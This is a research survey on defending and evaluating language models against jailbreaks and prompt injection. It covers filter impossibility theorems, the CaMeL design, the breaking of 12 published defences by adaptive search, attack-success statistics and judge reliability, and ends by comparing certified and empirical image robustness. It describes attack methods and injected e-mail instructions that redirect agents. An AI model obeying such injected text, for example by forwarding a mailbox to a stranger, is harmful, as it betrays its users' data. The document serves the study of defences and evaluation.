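Erase-and-check can only be as good as its filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a standard kind of cryptographic assumption, no good prompt filter exists for some language models. They consider a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it on. Its developers may query the model while building it, but the finished filter must run much faster than the model. It must also accept nearly all prompts from some varied source of innocent ones, because otherwise it could reject everything.

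Ball and colleagues assume that time-lock puzzles exist. A sender can quickly lock a message in such a puzzle, but nobody else can read it without a long computation, even with many processors working in parallel. Under this assumption, they prove that for every sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a language model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The model has enough time to work out the request in a harmful prompt, but the filter does not.

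Nobody has proved that time-lock puzzles exist, but cryptographers have several candidates. The speed condition is also reasonable, because a filter that needs as much compute as the model is unattractive. Ball and colleagues also ask who would check the judgement of a filter as capable as the model.

However, the theorem concerns a model designed for the proof and does not show that any existing model has such prompts. Ball and colleagues admit that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but say that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than 60 million dollars.

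Two further theorems cover any polynomial-time filter, so a slower one would not help. But they apply only if the model cooperates with the attacker, through a shared secret or a public key. The theorems resemble the earlier results on undetectable backdoors for classifiers, and Shafi Goldwasser worked on both papers.

Filters that read the model's reply have more information, but Ball and colleagues prove that these filters can also fail, even if they run for longer than the model. In this proof, however, they choose the definition of harm along with the model, and neither the model nor the filter can apply that definition directly. They note that an output filter is easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. The result matters more for replies whose harm is hard to see, such as a long business plan that subtly excludes certain customers.

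A filter may also rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. The limit on such filters depends on watermarks, which are hidden marks that show a text came from a particular model. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, some model has harmful prompts that remain harmful after every efficient filter restricted to those edits.

The theorems of Ball and colleagues support the claim that no method of building fast external filters works for every possible model. This is narrower than their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. A filter may still stop most attacks on a particular model. The theorems do not rule out safeguards that read a model's internal activity, since these could use computation that the model has already done. Developers can also train the model to refuse, or limit what the system can do after an attack succeeds.

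### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Limiting the system's actions works best against prompt injection, because developers can precisely define the property they want. For example, a program can record whether the address an assistant sends a file to came from a stranger's e-mail, while people may disagree about whether a reply is harmful. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025, uses such records to control an agent, a language model that can operate tools such as a mail program.

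CaMeL turns the user's request into a plan written in a restricted form of Python, which a separate program carries out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system labels data by origin and checks each use of a tool against a policy. CaMeL treats the language model as a black box, so its protection does not depend on the model's ability to recognise an attack.

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Ben the minutes attached to Anna's latest e-mail. Before reading the e-mail, the system writes a plan with three steps: find the e-mail, take the attachment and send it to Ben. An instruction in the e-mail to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger therefore cannot add a fourth step.

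The labels matter when the plan needs information from untrusted text. If the user asks the assistant to send the minutes to whatever address Anna gives, an attacker who can alter her e-mail can supply a different address. The plan is unchanged, but the label shows that the address came from an e-mail. A policy can then block the message or require the user to confirm it.

The intended guarantee is that untrusted text cannot choose the system's actions and can supply details for them only where the policy allows it. This covers every possible wording of an injection. An error in the policy or in the program that enforces it could break the guarantee, just as bugs in certifiers produced false certificates for images.

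A conventional sandbox restricts the kinds of action a program may take. It is less precise than CaMeL's checks, which can distinguish between two messages sent with the same tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives the example of a sandbox that permits e-mail. An injected instruction can still cause private data to be sent out in a plausible message, because the sandbox does not check where the data came from.

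Some attacks remain possible even if the guarantee holds. An injection can still falsify a summary of an e-mail, and a user who believes the summary may act on it. The design does not stop jailbreaks either, because the harmful request comes from the user, whom the system trusts. Some legitimate tasks also conflict with the guarantee. If a user asks the assistant to do whatever an e-mail says, the system cannot write the full plan without letting the e-mail influence it. It must refuse, ask for confirmation or relax the rule.

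According to *Operationalizing CaMeL*, some features of Python, such as its error handling, make programs hard to analyse and prevent strong guarantees about where private information flows. For example, if a plan stops with an error only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone who sees it stop learns that the file contains that word. The paper recommends replacing Python with a simpler language designed for security, with explicit conditions and limits on how often a program may repeat a step.

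## How sound are the evaluations of attacks and defences on language models?

Certificates for language models cover few realistic attacks, so most claims about defences rest on experiments. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that these experiments are even less reliable than those on image classifiers. They think the field's current problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than its earlier ones, and that another decade of work may bring little meaningful progress.

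### Why language models are harder to test

For chatbots, there is no norm ball limiting how far an attacker can change the input and no agreed definition of harm, so it is unclear what counts as an attack. For example, getting a model to repeat a harmful passage word for word produces harmful text without revealing a new weakness.

Searching for attacks is also harder, because a program has to replace whole tokens and has no differentiable formula for harmfulness. Attack programs therefore optimise for a substitute goal, such as getting the model to begin its reply by agreeing to help. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random and note that people still find stronger attacks than programs do. As a result, defenders cannot automatically generate strong attacks to train against.

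Evaluators have to rely on fallible judges of harm. They must also check that a defended model is still useful, since a model that refused every request would look perfectly safe. Companies update their models without notice, so other researchers often cannot repeat a test on the same system.

Prompt injection is a partial exception, because a test program can check whether the agent took the forbidden action.

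Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their argument. Some researchers say that the problems look harder only because the field has moved from toy problems to real security. Rando and colleagues partly accept this, and ask researchers to state in each paper whether its purpose is to expose a real danger or to advance scientific understanding. For work meant to advance understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems.

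Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because a model never needs to explain how to build explosives, whereas a classifier must still recognise the objects that attackers imitate. Critics reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions. Some newer defences look for signs of harm in a model's internal activity, but later attacks evaded similar detectors for adversarial images.

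A third group hopes that several layers of safeguards will make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues agree that such layers protect users, but object that outsiders cannot properly test systems that are complex and secret. Finally, many people point out that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues think this may be true of the average attack, but see little progress against the worst ones.

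Researchers who see little hope of defences with principled foundations are probably too pessimistic. CaMeL, a system that controls what an agent may do with untrusted data, does not need a definition of harm or a list of attacks.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

The strongest evidence that defences are poorly evaluated came in October 2025. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

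They used four kinds of search, all of which propose candidate attacks, score the results and use the most promising candidates to propose new ones.

- Gradient search adapts the methods used on images. The researchers found it unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to attack. The model makes five attempts in a row, seeing the reply and a score each time, and the researchers ran 32 such sessions for each test case.
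- Evolutionary search keeps a collection of promising attempts and asks a language model to produce variations on them.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Together they beat every challenge.

The table shows the results of the automatic searches for 11 of the defences.

| Defence | Idea | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Mark the trusted text with special symbols | Above 95% |
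| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Add a safety prompt optimised against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Train the model on jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Train the model on prompt injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on prompt injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Screen text with a separate filter | Above 90% |
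| PIGuard | Screen text with a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Run the agent twice and compare its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

The twelfth defence, Data Sentinel, is meant to stop an injection from switching a model to a different task. Under attack, the model did the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

MELON's developers called it a "provable defense" in the title of their paper. Whatever they proved does not cover these attacks.

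Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand, so mistakes by automatic judges do not explain the results. They followed each defence's original test where they could and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work, so the attacks' success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. They also deliberately gave the attacker a lot of computing power, so the results show that the defences can be broken, but not how much computing power an attack needs. A filter that forces attackers to run a long search can still stop casual attackers, and Nasr and colleagues recommend filters as a useful but limited precaution.

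On a selected set of scenarios, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants 100% of the time. This comparison favours the humans, because it counts a scenario as broken if any contestant succeeded. It still shows that a defence can be weak even if it survives a good automatic search. *Claudini* reports that in March 2026 AI agents devised search algorithms that beat one safety filter on up to 80% of test queries, compared with 48% for the best of more than 30 published algorithms. The failure of an older attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it was before.

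### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

Many of the original tests used a fixed list of known attacks. When Nasr and colleagues ran such a list against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, attack success rates were as low as 1%. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on the same benchmark. A defence can do well on a published list only because its developers trained it on similar attacks, and real attackers will try others.

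*Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, describes a benchmark in which one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios. The attacker sees the earlier replies and can change its approach for up to 15 rounds, while the defender starts afresh each round. The attack success rate is between 0% and 1% if only the first round counts, and between 8.3% and 19.0% over all 15 rounds.

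Some of this increase may come from repeated attempts rather than from adapting. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time has a 14% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁵) of succeeding at least once in 15 independent attempts. To measure the value of adapting, researchers have to compare 15 adaptive attempts with 15 that ignore the earlier replies.

The results also depend on the choice of attacker, since three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. Overall averages hid large differences between models. Attacks succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 36% to 80% for Opus and 1% to 30% for GPT-5.4. Defenders' rankings varied a great deal between scenarios, so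 a benchmark with different scenarios could have ranked a different model first.

### How many attempts count as one

An attack success rate is usually the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply, not the share of replies that were harmful. If a researcher sends each of 50 requests 100 times, and each request gets exactly one harmful reply, the attack success rate is 100% even though 1% of the replies are harmful.

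If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for a single attempt and 63% for 100 attempts. This increase comes entirely from the number of attempts, since the attack and the model are the same in both cases.

Published comparisons have mixed up success rates measured over different numbers of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a paper that reported 89% success for its own attack and 31% for GCG, the attack that adds an optimised suffix. The new attack had 392 attempts at each request, using 49 settings of the model and eight replies for each setting. GCG had one. Over 392 independent attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance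 of at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that measures survival after two years for one treatment and after three years for the other.

A repeat of the experiment tested whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable. One setting, temperature, controls how random the replies are. A single attempt succeeded about 20% of the time at all but the highest temperatures, but the success rate over 49 attempts rose with temperature.

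A higher temperature spreads the successes over more requests. If two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do, the success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If all ten requests succeed 20% of the time, the rate is also 20% for one attempt, but almost 100% over 49 attempts.

Simply repeating a request is therefore a strong attack. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request. Against Llama 2 7B, the best method had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others were below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests to the same model 50 times at a high temperature, without any jailbreak, and reached 83%. Their judge differed from the original, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak that gets many attempts should have to beat simple repetition with the same number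 of attempts.

Some of those requests were also not very harmful. One was a question about how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one clear violation among ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence about a model's safety.

Changing the number of replies allowed per request can reverse the ranking of attacks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared two attacks on the model Vicuna. DeepInception succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply per request, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25 replies. When both attacks had at most five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. The second test also gave the rewriting attack fewer starting points, so the number of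 replies may not explain the whole change.

### Judges that disagree with people

Early studies often counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply contained none of a list of refusal phrases, such as "I cannot help". But a model may avoid those phrases and still say nothing useful. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, designed a stricter test, StrongREJECT. A language model decides whether the reply refuses the request and rates how specific and convincing it is, and the program calculates

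score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here "refused" is 1 or 0, and both ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but is incoherent scores zero, just like a refusal.

Souly and colleagues compared automatic judges with people on 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated harm by 0.484 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.012. They also compared each judge's ranking of 17 jailbreak methods with the human ranking, where a correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The correlation was 0.846 for StrongREJECT but −0.394 for phrase matching, which tended to give higher scores to the jailbreaks that people found less effective. This is partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make its answers worse.

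Nguyen and colleagues found an extreme disagreement between two measures of an attack's success. They tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages on three models. It succeeded on 96.0% of requests according to phrase matching, the highest rate of eight attacks, but on only 2.7% according to a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions, the lowest rate of the eight. Of the 50 Vicuna replies they read, 31 simply translated the request back into English.

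They also sent unaltered requests to Llama 2. With one reply per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 replies per request, the attack success rate was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by the language-model judge. One of the researchers read the replies and estimated the rate at about 42%. Repetition therefore exposed some real failures, though far fewer than phrase matching suggested.

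The choice of judge can change which model looks least safe. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 attacks to each of seven models. When they judged success by phrase matching, Llama 3.1 8B was the most vulnerable, with 40.8% of attacks succeeding, compared with 39.6% for Mistral 7B. When a language model was the judge, the rates were 18.4% for Llama and 62.0% for Mistral.

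Much of Llama's apparent weakness came from mismatched apostrophes. The program's list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes, so it counted at least 49 of Llama's refusals with curly ones as successful attacks. Correcting this alone lowers the measured attack success rate from 40.8% to about 21%. The second judge is not a reliable standard either, because Niloy and Rahaman have not yet compared it with human judgements. It also counts partly harmful replies. Across all models, it found some harm in 29.1% of replies but rated only 2.6% as fully harmful.

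### How good are the better judges?

Recent studies seem to contradict each other about language-model judges. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) tested six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies and found that StrongREJECT and HarmBench, another common judge, agreed strongly with the labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges, including HarmBench, against 6,642 human labels and concluded that the judges did little better than chance. On one model's replies to plain requests, HarmBench was right only 45% of the time, in a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

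The difference may come from which replies the researchers chose. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only replies that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the many obvious refusals that any judge gets right. By the paper's counts, people judged 1,437 (about 22%) of the flagged replies harmful, although its text attaches the percentages to the wrong groups.

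A judge can be accurate overall and still be wrong about most of the jailbreaks it reports. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and a judge flags all 10 along with 40 harmless ones. It classifies 96% of the replies correctly, but 40 of the 50 jailbreaks it reports are false.

The more attempts an attack makes, the more likely a judge is to count a harmless reply as a success. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, then 100 harmless replies to a request will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In one comparison from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relies on many attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. Using several judges helps less, because judges sometimes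 agreed almost unanimously on a wrong verdict.

Judges can also favour one model over another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

measured rate = (share of harmful replies flagged) × (true rate) + (share of harmless replies flagged) × (1 − true rate).

A judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look considerably safer than the other. For example, two models might each give harmful replies 50% of the time. If the judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 30% of the harmless ones from the first model, that model's measured rate of harmful replies is 60%. If it flags 76% and 16% for the second, the measured rate is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both models.

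A test can also overstate how well a defence works when both use the same kind of judge. Rando and colleagues describe a system that blocks every reply its built-in judge considers unsafe. If the evaluators use the same judge, the measured attack success rate is zero by definition, even if the judge misses 20% of harmful replies and the system lets them through.

Human labels can still disagree about whether a reply is harmful, because researchers ask labellers different questions. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. StrongREJECT measures how useful the answer would be to an attacker. A willing but incompetent reply is therefore harmful by the first definition and nearly harmless by the second.

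### Forecasting from many attempts

Researchers cannot try every attack, but they can run one attack many times and estimate its chance of succeeding with more attempts. This approach falls between search and proof. In the simplest case, an attack fails in all 300 independent attempts at a request. If its true success rate were 1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so researchers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. The rate could still be 0.1%, and an attacker with 10,000 attempts would then almost certainly succeed.

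*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) made forecasts for an attack that sends many randomly altered versions of each request. It fitted the formula

−log(attack success rate) = a · N^(−b)

to results from 1,000 attempts, where N is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants. Forecasts for up to about ten times as many attempts had an average error of 4.6%.

This power-law curve is surprising at first, because the chance of failing on any single request falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the average over many requests can fall much more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and the rest of the curve depends on requests with very small chances of success. For one version of Llama 3, there were too few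 of these hard requests, and the curve did not follow a power law.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model these unequal chances directly. They assume that the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. After n attempts at each request, they fit the curve to the number of successes and forecast

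rate after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − rate after n attempts) · (n/N)^α.

Suppose 60% of requests have produced a harmful reply after 100 attempts. The forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84% if α is 0.4 but 75% if α is 0.2, because a smaller α means more of the remaining requests have tiny chances of success. In the paper's tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were wrong by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

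The forecasts also show why a single attempt is a poor basis for comparing attacks. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but more successful after 15.

These methods assume that attempts are independent and that the attack, the model and the judge stay the same, so their results don't cover an attacker who learns from failures or switches to a better method. Randomised smoothing also relies on samples, but a theorem extends its conclusion to every change within the certified radius, while no such theorem extends the failure rate of one jailbreak to another.

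The assumed distribution matters too, because the forecast depends mostly on requests that have not yet succeeded. If a request has a 0.1% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time, and 1,000 attempts will all fail about 37% of the time. After 100 failures, researchers can hardly tell such a request from one that can never succeed. Under a Beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so the forecast share of requests that succeed at least once approaches 100% as N grows. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, the real share would never exceed 80%.

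Earlier researchers saw success rise faster than the power law predicts after enough attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that this may be an effect of small datasets. On a finite list of requests that can all succeed eventually, the hardest is the last one still failing, and the curve then takes on its exponential shape.

A similar approach estimates the risk from untested requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) first estimates how likely each request in a sample is to produce a harmful reply. If a share q of requests has a risk above some threshold, then n new requests include at least one such high-risk request with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To estimate risks higher than any in the sample, researchers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to predict rare floods from ordinary river levels.

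Such forecasts are still rough. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst risk among up to 90,000. Its better method had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about five if the logarithms are natural. For 10,000 new requests, increasing the sample from 100 to 1,000 reduced the error from 2.15 to 1.29. The calculation also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the sample. That may be reasonable for ordinary users, but an attacker will look for requests that the sample does not represent.

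## How do proved and measured robustness compare, and which gets more research?

Language models have few certificates to compare with attack results, but researchers have certified and attacked networks on small images under the same norm and at the same radius. The table compares the highest certified accuracy in several published comparisons with the highest accuracy under a strong ℓ∞ attack. The two figures in each row come from different networks.

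| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy, certified network | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy, attacked network | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 99.47% | 0.44 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 98.85% | 95.02% | 99.51% | 1.04 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.78% | 54.75% | 74.97% | 95.76% | 33.19 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.28% | 27.58% | 44.07% | 82.45% | 26.79 |

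The attacked CIFAR networks are the vision transformers of Wu and colleagues. The certified ones are versions of SortNet, a design from *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) in which each class score is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞ distance. Changing the input by ε moves each score by at most ε, so a prediction is certified if the top score leads every other by more than 2ε. Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues got the figures in the table by adding generated images to SortNet's training data, in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023).

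Much of the gap on CIFAR-10 comes from accuracy on clean images, of which SortNet classifies only 54.75% correctly. Among the images each network classifies correctly, SortNet is provably robust on 76% and the transformer withstands attack on 78%. On CIFAR-100, SortNet leads by this measure, 63% to 53%. The measure probably favors SortNet, since the images a weak classifier gets right tend to be easy ones.

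The gap on CIFAR-10 is smaller under ℓ2 at radius 0.5. The transformer kept 86.06% accuracy under attack, and smoothing with a diffusion model and a fine-tuned classifier certified 65.5%. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports a further improvement of 6.1 points over the previous best method in its comparison. That result comes from 512 test images, and each certificate takes at least 100 million network evaluations. Smoothing can use any large pretrained network, which partly explains why it loses less accuracy.

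The table omits ImageNet because ℓ∞ certificates there lag far behind measured robustness. At the usual ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, the 30 robust models in *VanillaBench* average 46.69% accuracy under attack. Smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of about 6.1 to certify robustness at that ℓ∞ radius, but its certified accuracy is already down to 23.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 3.

### What causes the gap

Let A be the attacked network and B the certified one. The gap between their two figures is the sum of three parts, each a share of the test set:

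gap = (A's adversarial examples that no attack found) + (A's true robust accuracy − B's) + (B's robust images that no verifier could certify).

Results that give both figures for one network help to separate these parts. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, reran the main certified training methods on one seven-layer network, then certified and attacked every result. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, did the same for a new method. They train a "student" network to reproduce the answers of an adversarially trained "teacher", while a second term in the loss keeps the student's interval bounds tight. The two networks have the same architecture, so comparing them shows roughly how much performance is lost by making a network's robustness provable.

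| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | About 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
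| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | About 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The zeros come from only ten images per teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A verifier that could certify a quarter of all images would still fail on all ten about 6% of the time. But De Palma's verifier failed on all 500 images it tried with a similar network, so the true figure is probably very low.

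On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the distance from the student's certified 35.84% to the transformer's 74.97% breaks down as follows:

- 0.85 points separate the student's certified accuracy from its accuracy under attack. Loose bounds and missed attacks on the student cannot add up to more than this.
- 5.30 points separate the student from its teacher under attack.
- 32.98 points separate the teacher from the transformer, which has a different design and learned from far more images.

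Most of the gap therefore comes from differences between the models. Missed attacks on the teacher and the transformer could in principle account for all of the last two steps, because neither network has certificates. Past results from adversarial training suggest a much smaller effect, since later attacks lowered the measured robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by only about three percentage points.

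Loose bounds still matter because they lead researchers to use weaker models. SortNet shows that another design can partly avoid this problem, since its certified accuracy of 41.78% almost equals the teacher's 41.99% accuracy under attack.

At smaller radii, undecided images make up more of the gap. At 2/255, the student's accuracy under attack is 4.02 points below its teacher's, and its certified accuracy is another 3.31 points lower. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, undecided images make up most of the gap. Training for the tightest bounds doesn't guarantee the highest certified accuracy. At 2/255, Mao and colleagues left 0.11% of images undecided with plain interval training and certified 55.99%. MTL-IBP, which mixes interval bounds with attacks, left 3.28% undecided but certified 64.41%.

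Mao and colleagues also measured how certified training simplifies a network. They added random noise to MNIST images and counted the ReLUs that switched on or off. At radius 0.1, a network trained on interval bounds had about a third as many switching ReLUs as an adversarially trained one. When fewer ReLUs switch, a verifier has fewer cases to check, but the network has fewer ways to respond to differences between images. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, certified training had difficulty keeping enough neurons active.

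Data and computing power account for some of the difference between the models. Wu and colleagues raised a smaller transformer's accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack from 56.85% to 73.77% by adding generated images. The largest gain Altstidl and colleagues got for SortNet on CIFAR-10 was 5.28 points, and their best result was only 1.39 points above the previous record. They found that extra images helped most when a network did much better on its training images than on new ones, so a certified network that can barely fit its training images has less to gain.

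The two groups also had very different resources. Altstidl and colleagues used a single A100 GPU and did not enlarge their ℓ∞ networks because that would have required too much compute. Wu and colleagues trained on a TPU v4-256, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Some of the 33-point gap may come from this difference, though SortNet's small gains from extra data suggest that more resources alone would not close it.

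A weak attack can also make the gap between measured and proved robustness look larger. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that smoothed classifiers' accuracy under attack was 16 to 32 percentage points higher than their certified accuracy. The paper attributes this gap to its cautious statistical bound. But it used transfer attacks, which are built on one model and tried on another, and a direct attack might have lowered the measured accuracy.

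### Counting the research

RobustBench puts the number of papers on adversarial robustness at more than 3,000 but does not divide them into proofs and experiments. Its CIFAR-10 leaderboard for ℓ∞ attacks gives a crude indication of the split. The leaderboard lists 98 robust models from 68 papers and code releases, and RobustBench labels only one of the models (about 1%) as verifiably robust.

This figure is certainly too low, because RobustBench focuses on empirical defences and refers readers interested in verification to other work. If we count more generously and add the nine other certified training methods that Mao, Melis, Altstidl and their colleagues compare at the same radius, certified methods make up 10 of 77 entries, or 13%.

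The two counts suggest that far more researchers have worked on empirical defences for this benchmark than on certified ones, but neither is an estimate for the whole field. The leaderboard's newest models date from 2024, and the comparisons of certified methods include only the more competitive ones. Both counts also omit papers on verifiers, smoothing and impossibility theorems, which would raise the share of proofs, and papers on new attacks, which would lower it.

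### Should researchers aim for proofs?

Some researchers think that only guarantees can end the cycle in which one group publishes a defence and another breaks it. Microsoft Research's *Provable guarantees come to the rescue to break attack-defense cycle* (2019) makes that case in its title. The leaderboard provides good evidence for it. One network there, built on a type of differential equation, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adversarial examples made for the network it was based on then helped lower this to 64.20%. The one verifiably robust model has a proved accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under attack. If the proof is sound, future attacks can lower its measured accuracy by at most 0.40 points.

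That model also misclassifies more than half of clean images. *VanillaBench* suggests that a company might accept a loss of 2 points in clean accuracy in exchange for robustness but find a model that loses 10 points unusable. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench are on average 5.85 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary model. The certified SortNet is 44.75 points less accurate, a loss that almost no user would accept for a guarantee at the usual ℓ∞ radius.

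Another objection is that few real attackers face the problem that norm balls describe. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini separates robustness to worst-case attacks from robustness to practical ones and asks who the worst-case adversary is supposed to be. He points out that cryptographers took less than six years to reach AES, a cipher he calls "basically perfect", while researchers in his own field were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. He wants more attacks and defences on practical systems. He is not dismissing proofs, though, since the result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet.

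Distance is a poor measure of what an attacker has achieved. Carlini's slides show different pictures at the same ℓ2 distance of 75 from an original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, brightening every value of an ImageNet photograph by 0.19 covers that distance and leaves the object easy to recognise. Turning a white square of 43 by 43 pixels black covers the same distance, and could hide a small object. Moving a picture of black text by a single pixel changes some values from one extreme to the other, which puts it far outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, although nobody would read it differently.

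The usual reply, which Carlini and colleagues gave in their 2019 guidelines, is that small perturbations are a necessary first test. This holds for an attacker who uploads an image file and can set every pixel exactly. It is less convincing for attackers who can't make every small perturbation but can make other changes. The attackers in the PDF experiment of Biggio and colleagues could only add keywords, and someone who holds a printed sign up to a camera cannot control each pixel to within 8/255. A model could fail the small-perturbation test and still resist such attackers.

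Passing the test is weak evidence of robustness to larger changes. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption absent from their training data. Certified training generally worked better than ordinary training, but both certified and adversarial training failed on changes in brightness, which hardly affect human readers.

Norm-ball research can be worthwhile even if no real attacker stays within a norm ball. RobustBench lists uses in transfer learning, interpreting networks and making them generalise better. *Unsolved research problems vs. real-world threat models* (2019) argues for distinguishing unsolved research problems from real-world threats, which it says journalists and policymakers often fail to do. A paper that improves certified accuracy at 8/255 may be good science, but it should not claim to have made a deployed system safer unless it names an attacker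 the certificate would stop.

Guarantees can cover properties other than robustness within a norm ball, so the objection to norm balls does not apply to proof in general. CaMeL's guarantee, for example, covers the actions that untrusted text can cause. For image classifiers, nobody has yet found a property that covers realistic changes and that developers can state as exactly as a norm ball.
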